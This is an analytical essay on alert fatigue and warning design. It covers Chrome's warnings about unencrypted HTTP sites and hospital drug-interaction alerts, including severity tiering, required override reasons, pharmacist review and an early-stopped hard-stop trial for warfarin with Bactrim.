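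Google included the default warning in Chrome 154 as planned, according to *谷歌 Chrome 154 浏览器发布*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The report dates the version's announcement to September 22, 2026, slightly ahead of schedule. On October 21, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that Google had extended the warning to all users.

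The warning is a soft stop, and users can turn it off in Chrome's settings, so it is not strictly mandated friction.

About one page visit in 50 still used HTTP, and Thompson and colleagues thought that warning about all of them would be quite disruptive. Chrome therefore remembers when a user has allowed a site and asks again only if they haven't visited it for at least two weeks. This removes most of the repetition that may have inflated Chrome's click-through rate in 2013. Chrome also doesn't warn about private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, because their owners can't easily get a certificate and an attacker would have to be on the same local network to exploit them.

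Google first tried the default on a small percentage of users. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. Early data from the full release are consistent with the test. According to Google figures quoted by Help Net Security, nearly 95% of desktop users see no HTTP warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. Rates on phones are lower.

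If the 5% of desktop users who see any warnings in a week see two on average, the average across all desktop users is about five warnings a year. At 10 seconds each, they would take less than a minute, so Herley's argument that security advice often takes more time than it saves is weaker here than it was for daily vigilance. However, these figures cover only how often warnings appear, not how often people click through them.

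### Fixing the sites before warning the users

Google could keep the number of warnings low mainly because most sites had already switched to HTTPS. In 2015 only about 30% to 45% of page visits in Chrome used HTTPS, so a warning on every unencrypted page would have interrupted more than half of all visits. By about 2020 the share had reached 95% to 99%, and it has risen little since. Excluding private addresses, it is now about 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and more than 99% on Android and Mac.

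Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most remaining HTTP traffic and expected them to switch before the release. Many used HTTP only to redirect visitors to an encrypted page, and Thompson and colleagues thought these companies had never considered the issue.

Warnings about unencrypted sites are infrequent, but nearly all of them may be false alarms by the standard of drug alerts. The browser warns when an attack is possible, and most visits to these sites presumably pass without one. Google made the warnings tolerable by reducing the number of unencrypted sites people visit, rather than by predicting more accurately which visits are dangerous. The nearest equivalent in a hospital would be to correct the allergy lists before turning on the allergy alerts.

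The next full-page warning follows a similar order. Starting March 15, 2027, Chrome plans to stop trusting certificates that depend on an older type of signing key held by certification authorities, the organizations that issue certificates. Users who visit affected sites will then see the warning. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* reports that the company has already contacted every authority that uses such keys, and it urges site owners to replace their certificates before the deadline.

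## Tiered warnings: interrupting only for the most serious dangers

Google could keep Chrome's warning about unencrypted sites rare mainly because most sites had already switched to encryption. Hospitals can't remove most drug interactions in the same way, because many patients need several medicines at once, some of which interact. But hospitals can decide which interactions justify interrupting a doctor. *Tiering* means sorting warnings by severity and giving each level a different degree of interruption.

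### Who sets the levels and what each one looks like

Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, began tiering its drug-interaction alerts in 2001. In *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level*, Paterno (2006) counted the alerts that 1,510 clinicians in 31 of the group's primary care practices received over one year.

| Level | What the doctor sees | What she has to do | Alerts in the year |
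|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A box naming the two drugs | Stop one of them | 73 (0.4%) |
| 2 | A box naming the two drugs | Stop one of them or give a reason for keeping both | 3,770 (22.7%) |
| 3 | A line of text on the prescribing screen | Nothing | 12,760 (76.9%) |

Level 1 is for pairs of drugs that doctors should never combine, such as sildenafil (Viagra) and the nitrates people take for chest pain, which together can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The alert is a hard stop, so the doctor cannot continue the order without agreeing to stop the other drug. The average clinician would see a Level 1 alert about once in 20 years and a Level 2 alert two or three times a year. The typical clinician in the New York clinics received about 1,000 drug alerts a year, including allergy alerts.

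A committee at Partners assigned the levels and sought the agreement of clinical leaders at each site. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) describes how the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium combine a vendor's ratings with local review. The hospital buys a database that sorts interactions into eight categories. A group of its own physicians and pharmacists re-sorts the interactions in the three most serious categories into "very severe", "severe" and "other". To override a very severe alert, a doctor has to type a reason and enter a password. A severe alert also interrupts her, but she can dismiss it without a reason. The rest appear only in a ribbon on the order screen.

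### What happened when hospitals added or removed tiers

The best-known comparison involves two Partners hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service, though only one tiered its alerts. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues analyzed 71,350 alerts from February 2004 to February 2005 (*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, 2009). Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other.

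For the most severe alerts, doctors complied 100% of the time at the tiered hospital, where a hard stop left them no way to refuse, and 34% of the time at the untiered hospital. Doctors at the untiered hospital therefore went ahead with about two-thirds of the combinations that the committee thought nobody should prescribe.

Doctors at both hospitals could override moderately severe alerts. Those at the tiered hospital complied with 29% of them, compared with 10% at the other. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide about the comparison, suggests that doctors at the tiered hospital were less fatigued because fewer alerts interrupted them. But the hospitals had different staff and patients, and the comparison does not include the tiered hospital's compliance rate before it adopted tiers.

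Nidhi Shah and colleagues took a similar approach in 31 Boston-area practices, choosing a selective set of alerts and letting only the critical and high-severity ones interrupt. Over six months the software generated 18,115 alerts, of which 5,182 (29%) interrupted a clinician. Clinicians accepted 67% of the interruptive alerts, a far higher rate than in most studies of overrides.

But the study had no comparison group, and much of the high acceptance rate could come from leaving the milder alerts out of the calculation. If the software had interrupted clinicians for all 18,115 alerts and they had accepted only the same 3,500 or so, the rate would have been 19%. Tiering spared them 12,933 interruptions. At 10 seconds each, those would have taken about 36 hours across all the practices, or little more than an hour per practice. The case for tiering therefore depends mostly on whether it protects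 clinicians' attention.

Even with such a selective set of alerts, clinicians had good reasons for some overrides. *Computerized prescribing alerts can be designed to be widely accepted*, a summary of Shah's study, reports that in one group of overrides, the clinician was switching the patient from one drug to the other in 42% of cases, and the patient was already on long-term treatment with both in 21%.

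In May 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital, which belongs to Partners, ran something close to the reverse experiment when its outpatient clinics replaced a tiered record system with a commercial one from Epic. The hospital set it up so that all three alert levels interrupted the doctor and differed only in color, icon and label. Interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance fell from 100% to 8.4% for the most severe alerts and from 29.3% to 7.5% for medium-severity alerts.

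Epic's larger drug table probably added less important alerts, but acceptance also fell for the same pairs of drugs. For example, doctors' acceptance of alerts about warfarin with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin fell from 31.7% to 17.9%. The loss of tiers is one possible cause, but the new system also showed alerts when the doctor signed the order instead of when she chose the drug, and it let her dismiss a whole batch with one click.

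In March 2016 the hospital hid the lowest-severity alerts, which halved the number of interruptive interaction alerts. Acceptance rose from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for medium-severity ones. Each rate covers a single severity level, so the increases can't come from leaving the hidden alerts out of the calculation. This is some of the better evidence that trivial alerts distract doctors from serious ones, but the improvement was small, and doctors still overrode almost nine in ten of the most severe alerts.

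Severity labels alone seem to do little to make clinicians accept alerts. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009) analyzed 233,537 alerts from a prescribing system that 2,872 clinicians used in three states. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, clinicians in what appears to be the same study were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than milder ones. But in another set of 50,788 interaction alerts from hospitals and primary care, the odds of acceptance increased with severity (odds ratio 1.74, confidence interval 1.63 to 1.86). Because more severe alerts also describe worse dangers, the doctors may have been responding to the danger instead of the label.

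### When doctors override the top tier too

In the two years from January 2019, doctors at Leuven wrote about 4.2 million prescriptions, and the software issued 38,409 alerts in its top tier, "very severe", or fewer than one per 100 prescriptions. Doctors overrode 88.2% of these alerts, even though each override required a typed reason and a password.

Half of these alerts warned that a patient was about to receive two anticoagulants, which can cause severe bleeding. The software flagged any interacting drug ordered within seven days before or after the new one, whether or not the patient would take both at once. Doctors often switch patients from one anticoagulant to another around an operation, and even a correct switch triggered the alert. They overrode 92.2% of these alerts, most often with the reason "no concurrent therapy".

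Another 32% of the alerts concerned pairs of drugs that can both lengthen the QTc interval, a measurement from a heart tracing. A long interval can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. The software did not check the patient's latest tracing, so it warned about patients whose interval was normal.

Severity tiers sort dangers by how much harm they could do, which is H in the rule for when a warning is worth showing. They don't make the warnings more likely to be right. Taking two anticoagulants at once is dangerous, so the experts had good reason to put the pair in the top tier, but the software was poor at detecting when a patient was about to receive both.

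Pharmacists at Leuven also review overrides of very severe alerts. In 88 of the 8,159 anticoagulant alert overrides they reviewed (1.1%), the patient was in fact on both drugs, although the doctor had given "no concurrent therapy" as the reason for overriding. When the pharmacists pointed out the problem, the doctors accepted every recommendation. Van De Sijpe and colleagues interpret the 88 cases as a strong sign of alert fatigue. Some of the doctors may instead have planned to stop the first drug and forgotten, in which case their reason matched their plan and the alert came too early to catch the mistake.

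It is hard to tell whether Leuven's doctors resembled Hospital A's or Hospital B's in the earlier example. If the reviewed overrides were typical, doctors wrongly overrode about 190 anticoagulant alerts over the two years. They accepted about 1,500. If all the accepted alerts were warranted, doctors caught almost nine in ten real dangers despite a 92% override rate. If only a tenth were warranted, they caught fewer than half. In a survey that only about one in ten doctors responded to, 36% of those who answered a question about the least useful alert named this one, and 31% of those who answered a question about the most useful alert also named it.

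### Disagreement over severity and drift to the top

A tiered system depends on how drug interactions are ranked, and experts rank them differently. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that a panel of experts wanted severity to depend mainly on the risks and benefits of giving the two drugs together. Vendors of drug databases can't judge that for a particular patient, so they rate generic situations. One panelist thought an interaction should count as more severe if the doctor has an easy alternative. The panel's literature review found no consensus on how many severity levels there should be.

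Paterno gives the example of tramadol, a painkiller, and cyclobenzaprine, a muscle relaxant. One standard reference, *The Medical Letter*, listed no interaction between them, while another, Micromedex, rated the interaction "major" because of a risk of seizures. Partners put the pair in Level 2, where it produced 289 alerts in a year. Clinicians accepted 63% of them, well above the Level 2 average of 46%, even though the references disagreed about whether the danger existed.

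Partners and Penn Medicine also disagreed about warfarin with Bactrim. Partners put the pair in Level 2, and clinicians accepted 42% of those alerts. Penn Medicine considered it dangerous enough for a nearly hard stop.

National lists have not settled these differences. *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records* tested American record systems against a list of high-priority interactions sponsored by ONC, the federal health technology office. Researchers also looked for alerts on 15 high-priority types of interaction in five systems from four countries. Both US systems had all 15, the British and Korean systems had 11 each, and the Belgian system had nine. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, which compares three drug-interaction databases, calls for a universal framework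 for rating severity.

Rankings can also rise over time, because the experts who set them may feel the same pressure to over-warn as vendors do. In 2004 Partners showed warfarin with ciprofloxacin as a Level 3 line of text, but by 2014 the same outpatient system interrupted doctors for it. New evidence may have justified the change, and one drug pair doesn't establish a trend, but each promotion adds interruptions to a tier whose value depends on having few. Khan and Schnipper, drawing on their interviews at the Brigham, suggest judging an alert by whether its sensitivity and interruptiveness are proportional to the danger. More false alarms could then be acceptable for a critical danger, while an alert for a minor one would have to be more accurate or stay passive.

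### Dangers in the levels nobody sees

Doctors may not notice warnings in the lower tiers. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, a usability study, seven of 12 clinicians did not quickly notice a non-interruptive alert, and the researchers had to show them where it was. Some of the others found such alerts easy to see and liked being able to deal with them later.

At Partners, Level 3 included 1,041 alerts in one year about aspirin and similar drugs in patients taking anticoagulants. Doctors had probably prescribed both on purpose for many of those patients. Level 3 required no click, so the log contained no responses to these alerts, and Paterno did not calculate an acceptance rate for them. If a doctor missed an alert that mattered, the hospital would have had to learn of it from the patient's chart.

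Hiding a level altogether raises the same worry. One hospital's medication safety committee recommended that the system stop showing interaction alerts of "intermediate" severity. The number of interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and the acceptance rate rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. But those figures imply that the number of accepted alerts fell from about 400 to about 170. If the two periods were equally long, alerts led doctors to change about 230 fewer prescriptions. Some or all of those changes may have been unnecessary, but the higher acceptance rate can't show that.

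### Sending alerts to pharmacists

A hospital can also send an alert to someone other than the doctor. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles on medication alerts, excluding hard stops to study how doctors respond when they are free to refuse. It compared tiering, shortcuts for common corrections, requiring a reason for each override, and sending alerts to pharmacists, who then advised the doctor. Only the use of pharmacists appeared to increase acceptance.

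In the 22 studies that checked patients' charts for a change in the order, doctors accepted an average of 38.7% of alerts that interrupted them and 61.6% of advice that reached them in other ways. Of the seven alternatives to interruption, four used pharmacists, two used fax or mail, and one let doctors run the check themselves, so this comparison was not specific to pharmacists. The finding about pharmacists came from inspecting a graph of very few studies.

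Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists may deliver advice more politely than an alert in red capital letters, and that they filter out irrelevant alerts before calling. The filtering alone could account for a large difference in acceptance. At Leuven, pharmacists reviewed 14,320 overrides and made a recommendation in 453 cases (3.2%). Doctors accepted 79% of the recommendations, compared with 12% of the original alerts. But the roughly 359 accepted recommendations were only 2.5% of the overrides reviewed.

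Routing alerts this way moves the false alarms to someone else. Leuven's service, which also checks other kinds of prescription, takes a half-time post and runs every day except Sunday. That seems a modest amount of work if it catches 88 patients on two anticoagulants, among others. It also gives the hospital a second reader with time to open the chart, although the doctor's order may already have taken effect by then.

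The review could not combine its studies properly because some researchers measured acceptance by counting clicks inside the alert, while others searched the chart for later changes. Three studies used both methods on the same alerts, and the chart search produced rates about twice as high. In one, acceptance was 18% by clicks and 47% by charts. A doctor who dismisses the alert and then lowers the dose counts as an override under the click method. The chart method can overstate acceptance by including changes that the doctor would have made anyway.

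### Filtering by the patient's own data

The hospital in Leuven could reduce these problems by using information it already holds. Its software could skip the warning for two anticoagulants whose dates don't overlap, and it could check the latest QTc result before warning about two drugs that affect it. Van De Sijpe and colleagues cite studies in which filters that used patient data cut interaction alerts by more than 50%, 93.5% and 94%.

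Muylle and colleagues (2021) found that acceptance of drug interaction alerts rose from 6.3% to 25.5% after their hospital redesigned them. Doctors were about four times as likely to accept an alert while prescribing (risk ratio 4.02, confidence interval 3.17 to 5.10), but acceptance rose much less among nurses about to give a drug (risk ratio 1.16). How much tiering contributed is unclear, because the redesign also changed the display, the time windows and the use of patient data, and the study compared one period with another.

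In a narrower test, one hospital used patients' recent blood results to set the severity of alerts for drug pairs that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. The number of alerts fell from 1,461 to 89, and the share that doctors accepted rose from 24.4% to 87.6%. But the number they accepted fell from about 356 to 78. The difference may consist of needless changes to safe prescriptions, or it may include patients whose potassium was normal when the drugs were ordered and rose later because of them. To find out, researchers would need to follow potassium levels in patients who no longer triggered an alert.

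Clinicians seem to use patient data when an alert shows it. In a randomized trial in primary care, they were less likely to accept a potassium alert if it displayed a low potassium level. Their decisions may well have improved, since a drug that raises potassium is less dangerous for a patient whose level is low.

A hospital could also train a machine-learning model on old alerts to predict which ones doctors will override, and then hide those. But in Leuven's log, the 88 patients who really were on two anticoagulants appear as overrides with the reason "no concurrent therapy", just like the thousands of correct switches, so a model trained on doctors' responses would classify their alerts as false alarms too. Training on the pharmacists' judgments instead might not solve this, because a filter that hid every anticoagulant alert would match those judgments 98.9% of the time and still miss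 all 88 patients. A simple rule that checked whether the two prescriptions overlapped would probably do better here than a model trained to imitate the doctors.

### The cockpit rule

US design rules for large transport aircraft (14 CFR 25.1322) require three levels of cockpit alert. A *warning* is for a condition that pilots must know about and respond to immediately, a *caution* is for one they must know about immediately and respond to later, and an *advisory* is for one they must know about and may have to respond to later. Warnings and cautions must reach at least two senses, for instance through a light and a sound. Warnings are red and cautions are amber or yellow, and the rule restricts other uses of those colors in the cockpit.

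The levels depend on how soon the crew has to act, which is easier to agree on than severity. In prescribing, sildenafil with a nitrate would be a warning, because the danger begins with the first dose. Warfarin with Bactrim could be a caution, because the bleeding risk builds over days and the doctor can order the blood test after she finishes prescribing.

The rule also requires manufacturers to design the system to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. If a fault in the alerting system causes a distracting alarm, the crew must be able to silence it, but not with a control they might operate by accident or out of habit. The cockpit must then show clearly that the alert is off. The federal criterion for drug-interaction checks has no equivalent provisions.

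Hospitals would find the aviation standard hard to copy. Many cockpit alerts report a condition that sensors have already detected, such as an engine fire, while a drug alert predicts harm that usually won't happen. Aircraft manufacturers also design the cockpit as a whole and must get it certified, whereas a hospital combines a vendor's software, another firm's drug table and its own committee's decisions. The aviation rule also doesn't cover alarms outside the aircraft. Hussain and colleagues mention a 1997 plane crash that investigators linked to alarm fatigue, in which ground staff had disabled a minimum-altitude alarm because it gave so many false alerts.

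## Interruptive warnings: notices, required reasons and hard stops

A hospital uses tiering to decide which dangers justify interrupting a doctor. It also has to decide how much the doctor must do to override a warning. The table orders the options by how much they require of the doctor.

| Design | What the doctor must do to go ahead | Who else sees the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing | Nobody |
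| Click to dismiss | Click once | Nobody |
| Listed reason | Pick a reason from a menu | Nobody, unless someone audits the log |
| Visible written reason | Type an explanation | Anyone who opens the patient's record |
| Call to a colleague | Phone the pharmacist | The pharmacist |
| Full block | She cannot go ahead | Whoever can lift the block |

These designs differ in three ways. All except the passive notice interrupt the doctor. Each takes more effort than the one above it. The time and effort a required step takes, apart from any information it provides, is its *hassle cost*. From the visible written reason onward, someone else is likely to learn what the doctor decided. Most studies change two or three of these features at once, so we can't tell from a design's success alone which feature mattered.

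Researchers also define "hard stop" differently. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a study of how hospitals carried out a state law, applies the term to any alert that a prescriber must respond to before moving on. A review by Yale researchers, summarized in TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, reserves it for alerts that prevent an action altogether or let the user proceed only if a third party overrides them. This section uses the second meaning. The difference is large because, under the first meaning, a box that closes with a single click can count as a hard stop.

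### A passive notice against a required response

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested what a required response adds to a passive notice. The trial ran from August 2006 to December 2007 and randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts, which appeared when a clinician ordered warfarin together with an ibuprofen-type painkiller. Both drugs raise the risk of bleeding. The control group received the passive alert that came with the hospital's commercial ordering software, and the other group received a customized alert that they had to answer.

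Requiring a response showed no benefit. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 25% of the 464 customized alerts, which required a response, and 28% of the 560 passive ones. After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the customized alert, with a confidence interval of 0.69 to 2.16. The interval is wide enough that a required response could cut those odds by almost a third or double them.

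To dismiss the customized alert, the prescriber had to specify a "reason for override", according to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *Warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs nsaid customized alert*. So interrupting prescribers and requiring a reason did no better than a notice they could ignore. But the trial had no group without any alert, so it can't show whether either version changed what clinicians ordered.

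The wider literature does little to settle whether interruptive alerts work better than passive ones. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* counts 12 randomized trials of interruptive alerts, eight of which found improved prescribing. All four studies that used only passive alerts also found an improvement, but none was a randomized trial.

A recent study of outpatients with bacterial sinusitis, *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, found a large benefit from interrupting prescribers compared with showing them no alert. The software first recorded when the alert would have appeared without displaying it, then began showing it to prescribers in the second period. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30% (odds ratio 5.69, confidence interval 2.36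 to 13.72). Supportive care for the same illness, which the researchers tracked to check for other changes over time, rose only from 66% to 71%. A general improvement in care is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the study was not randomized. A passive notice might have achieved some of the same gain.

Each interruption was brief. Prescribers took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge the sinusitis alert. If that was typical, they spent about 30 seconds on alerts for each additional patient on the best treatment. Khan and Schnipper cite a large academic health system where interruptive alerts appeared 53,106 times a month and took about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or roughly five seconds each. These figures count only the time spent on each alert, not any loss of attention to the next one.

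### What a reason from a list reveals

Hospitals often require doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert, hoping that doctors will think twice and that the hospital will learn why they disagree. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, examined how primary care doctors in a network of 15 clinics responded to such an alert. It appeared when a doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled high blood pressure, and it contained two prechecked orders, one to start or increase a blood-pressure drug and one for a blood test.

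A doctor who did not want the orders could close the box by choosing one of five reasons or clicking "remind me next visit". Samal and colleagues call this a hard stop, but it is a soft stop by the definition used here, because the doctor could get past it alone. The alert appeared 1,243 times in a year, and doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time.

| Response | Times chosen | Share of all alerts |
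|---|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 23% |
| Will review chart | 188 | 15% |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 | 14% |
| Other | 81 | 7% |
| Will order different dose | 11 | 1% |
| Remind me next visit (a deferral, with no reason required) | 182 | 15% |

The three most common reasons account for 88% of the overrides, and all three are promises to do something later. To Samal and colleagues, they suggest that doctors read the recommendation and had sound clinical grounds for waiting. They may be right, since one high reading is a poor basis for a new prescription. But a doctor who only wanted to dismiss the warning would probably have chosen the same reasons, because they are plausible for almost any patient. The recorded reason doesn't show whether the doctor repeated the measurement.

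The reasons are even harder to interpret because the alert appeared when doctors opened the chart, often before they had spoken to the patient. "Will discuss with patient" may have been the only honest answer they could give. One doctor typed, "Never met him yet. This field is too early".

The 98 free-text comments are much more informative, although one was just "x". Some said that the patient had once had dangerous swelling or a severe allergic reaction to the recommended drug. Others said that the patient's readings at home were excellent, that the patient did not have kidney disease, or that a specialist was managing the blood pressure. A hospital could use comments like these to fix the rule behind the alert, for example by making it check the allergy list or send the alert to the specialist. But doctors left a comment for only about one alert in 13.

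Doctors could avoid the alert more easily by deferring it, which didn't require a reason. In 18 of the 182 deferrals, the doctor deferred the alert again at the next visit, and in some cases over several visits. Samal and colleagues suggest that some doctors were short of time and others used deferral as a workaround.

The alert still seems to have improved care. Doctors who saw it placed and signed orders in line with its recommendations for 49.9% of their patients, compared with 34.6% for doctors whose software hid it. Blood pressure also fell significantly more among patients whose doctors saw the alert. Doctors placed many of the recommended orders outside the alert. For example, they accepted the blood test in 28% of alerts but signed only a third of the orders they accepted. Samal and colleagues infer that the suggestion influenced orders that doctors placed later by the ordinary route.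 The override rate therefore understated the alert's effect, and the listed reasons did not reveal it either.

The design also produced a few errors. Samal and colleagues reviewed eight drug orders that doctors had cancelled as mistakes, and in four of them the patient had pointed out the error. One patient noticed losartan, a blood-pressure drug they had never taken, on a list of medicines. The doctor replied that there might have been a misunderstanding and cancelled the order. Prechecking the box saves work for a doctor who agrees with the recommendation, but a doctor can also prescribe a drug with a careless click.

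### Written reasons that colleagues can read

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, flu and acute bronchitis, though the drugs do not help. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the plan for a large trial of ways to reduce such prescribing, argues that educating doctors may have little effect if they already know the guidelines. The planned trial instead uses methods that rely on habits, reputation and self-image.

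In a trial published in JAMA in 2016, Daniella Meeker and colleagues randomly assigned 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, some or all of three interventions for 18 months. Every clinician first received education on the guidelines.

The first intervention, "suggested alternatives", displayed treatments other than antibiotics. The second, "accountable justification", prompted the clinician to type a reason for prescribing an antibiotic. The third, "peer comparison", sent clinicians emails comparing their rates of inappropriate prescribing with those of the best performers.

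Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, describe how the justification worked in a pilot study at a Chicago clinic. When a clinician began to prescribe an antibiotic for a respiratory infection, a box summarized the guideline and explained that other clinicians could read her reason in the patient's record. If she typed nothing, the record would state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Nothing appeared in the record if she cancelled the antibiotic. The box wasn't shown for patients with conditions such as heart failure, because the guidelines might not apply to them, and this would have removed some false alarms.

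The table gives the share of visits in the main trial at which clinicians prescribed an antibiotic inappropriately.

| Intervention | At the start | After 18 months | Change beyond the control group (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 points (−7.8 to 0.1) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 points (−9.1 to −2.9) |
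| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 points (−6.9 to −1.6) |

The written justification prevented about one unnecessary antibiotic prescription in every 14 visits, beyond the improvement in the control group. The control group's improvement was larger than the effect of any intervention. Its clinicians had taken the same course and knew they were in a study, and prescribing was probably falling anyway.

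The effect of suggested alternatives was not statistically significant, but the estimate is almost the same as the one for peer comparison, and its confidence interval only just includes zero. The trial gives good evidence that a visible written reason reduces prescribing, but much weaker evidence that it works better than a list of alternatives, because the two-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

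The pilot study found no benefit from written reasons. Among its 28 clinicians, the odds ratio for accountable justification was 0.98, with a confidence interval of 0.42 to 2.29. Inappropriate antibiotic prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% of visits across the whole group, and from 12% to under 4% among the four clinicians who received none of the interventions. Persell and colleagues suspected that clinicians had changed because they knew researchers were watching (the Hawthorne effect) or because clinicians in the same clinic had influenced each other. With so few inappropriate prescriptions left to prevent, the study could hardly have detected an effect from written reasons.

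Doctors might also avoid the box by recording a different diagnosis, such as sinusitis, for which antibiotics are sometimes appropriate. Persell and colleagues looked for this and found no sign of it.

### What happened after the prompts ended

Meeker's team followed the clinicians in the main trial for another 12 months after ending the interventions. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports the results, which cover 7,489 visits. They come from a separate statistical model, so the starting rates differ slightly from those in the table above.

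| Former intervention | Inappropriate prescribing when the prompts ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The justification group's rate of unnecessary antibiotic prescribing had been about eight points below the control group's, but a year later it was less than two points below. Only the peer comparison group still prescribed significantly fewer unnecessary antibiotics than the control group. So 18 months of writing reasons left little lasting habit, and a hospital that wanted the benefit would have to keep requiring reasons despite the hassle.

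Meeker's team suggested that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, while the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves. Debra Goff, an infectious disease pharmacist who was not involved, told CIDRAP that people comply when they know someone is watching, and that "public shaming works". But the emails in the pilot were not public. They gave each clinician their own rate, the rate of the best performers, and a message such as "You are not a top performer." If the main trial used the same format, its comparisons were also private.

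Peer comparison does not always work. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reviewed seven randomized studies of it and found that it changed what doctors prescribed in four. Two of the other three were pilot studies.

### A call to the pharmacist

The trial of a nearly hard stop for warfarin and Bactrim ran at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals in 2006 and 2007, overlapping with the painkiller trial. Strom and Schinnar (2011) explain in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* that some clinicians at the main hospital kept prescribing the two drugs together despite pharmacists' phone calls. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians, most of them doctors in training, to either the new alert or the usual phone call, and included 1,971 in the analysis.

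The alert blocked the order and displayed a message that combining warfarin with the antibiotic was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A clinician who wanted warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic had to stop the antibiotic first. Clinicians could also get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. They gave that reason for only seven alerts.

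Strom and Schinnar counted a response as desired if the prescriber did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the intervention group and 13.5% of the 148 control-group orders that would have triggered the alert. After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the block (odds ratio 0.12, confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). Few studies of drug alerts report an effect this large.

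The 10-minute measure has weaknesses, however. If a pharmacist phoned a control clinician after 15 minutes and she changed the order, the change did not count, but a clinician in the other group who meant to call the pharmacy and forgot counted as a success. The measure may also have missed some good responses to the block. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 78 of the 83 reorders in the group whose orders were blocked were for warfarin. The message told clinicians that warfarin would go through once they stopped the antibiotic, so some of those who reordered it may have been following the instructions.

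The block was most effective in its first three months. The share of desired responses then declined steadily, but it was still higher than in the control group at the end. Inattention probably does not explain the decline, because the order stayed locked whether or not the clinician read the message, but clinicians may have learned the quickest way to get past the block.

### Why the trial ended early

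The researchers checked each month for patients whose treatment the alert had accidentally delayed or stopped, and found four in all. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, did not get it preventively. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The university's ethics board judged these cases serious enough to end the trial in February 2007, about three weeks early.

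This reversed the board's earlier position. At first, the board was so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether the trial was ethical, even though the control group would receive the hospital's normal care.

There were good reasons to stop the trial early. Of the 52 patients involved in the intervention group's alerts, about one in 13 had treatment delayed or missed. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital argued in an editorial that the antibiotic was the single best drug for some serious infections. He thought that going without it was riskier for these patients than taking it with warfarin. The hospital could also return to the pharmacists' phone calls at once, so ending the trial did not leave patients unprotected. The trial was nearly over, so the researchers lost little data.

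The four patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, and nobody had counted the bleeds that the alert might have prevented. Strom and Schinnar wrote that it was unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, and that settling this would require reviewing the patients who received both drugs. The researchers looked only for delays that were likely or definitely due to the new alert, so a patient in the control group whose treatment was late for some other reason would not have been counted.

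The block produced the desired response about 85 more times than it would have at the phone calls' success rate. At an average of nearly four alerts per patient, that is roughly 23 more patients spared the combination, or about six for each patient whose treatment was delayed or missed. By this rough calculation, stopping was right if one such case did more harm than the combination would have done to six patients. That might well be true for a critically ill patient without the right antibiotic, but probably not for someone who missed one day of warfarin.

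The calculation assumes that the 10-minute measure was accurate, which is doubtful. The trial is better evidence about one block than about hard stops in general. Strom thought that clinicians had been distracted while ordering and had never made the call, and that a simpler process might reduce the delays. He also said that hospitals should use such alerts extremely judiciously, for example when a doctor prescribes isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Warfarin with Bactrim is different, because some patients need both.

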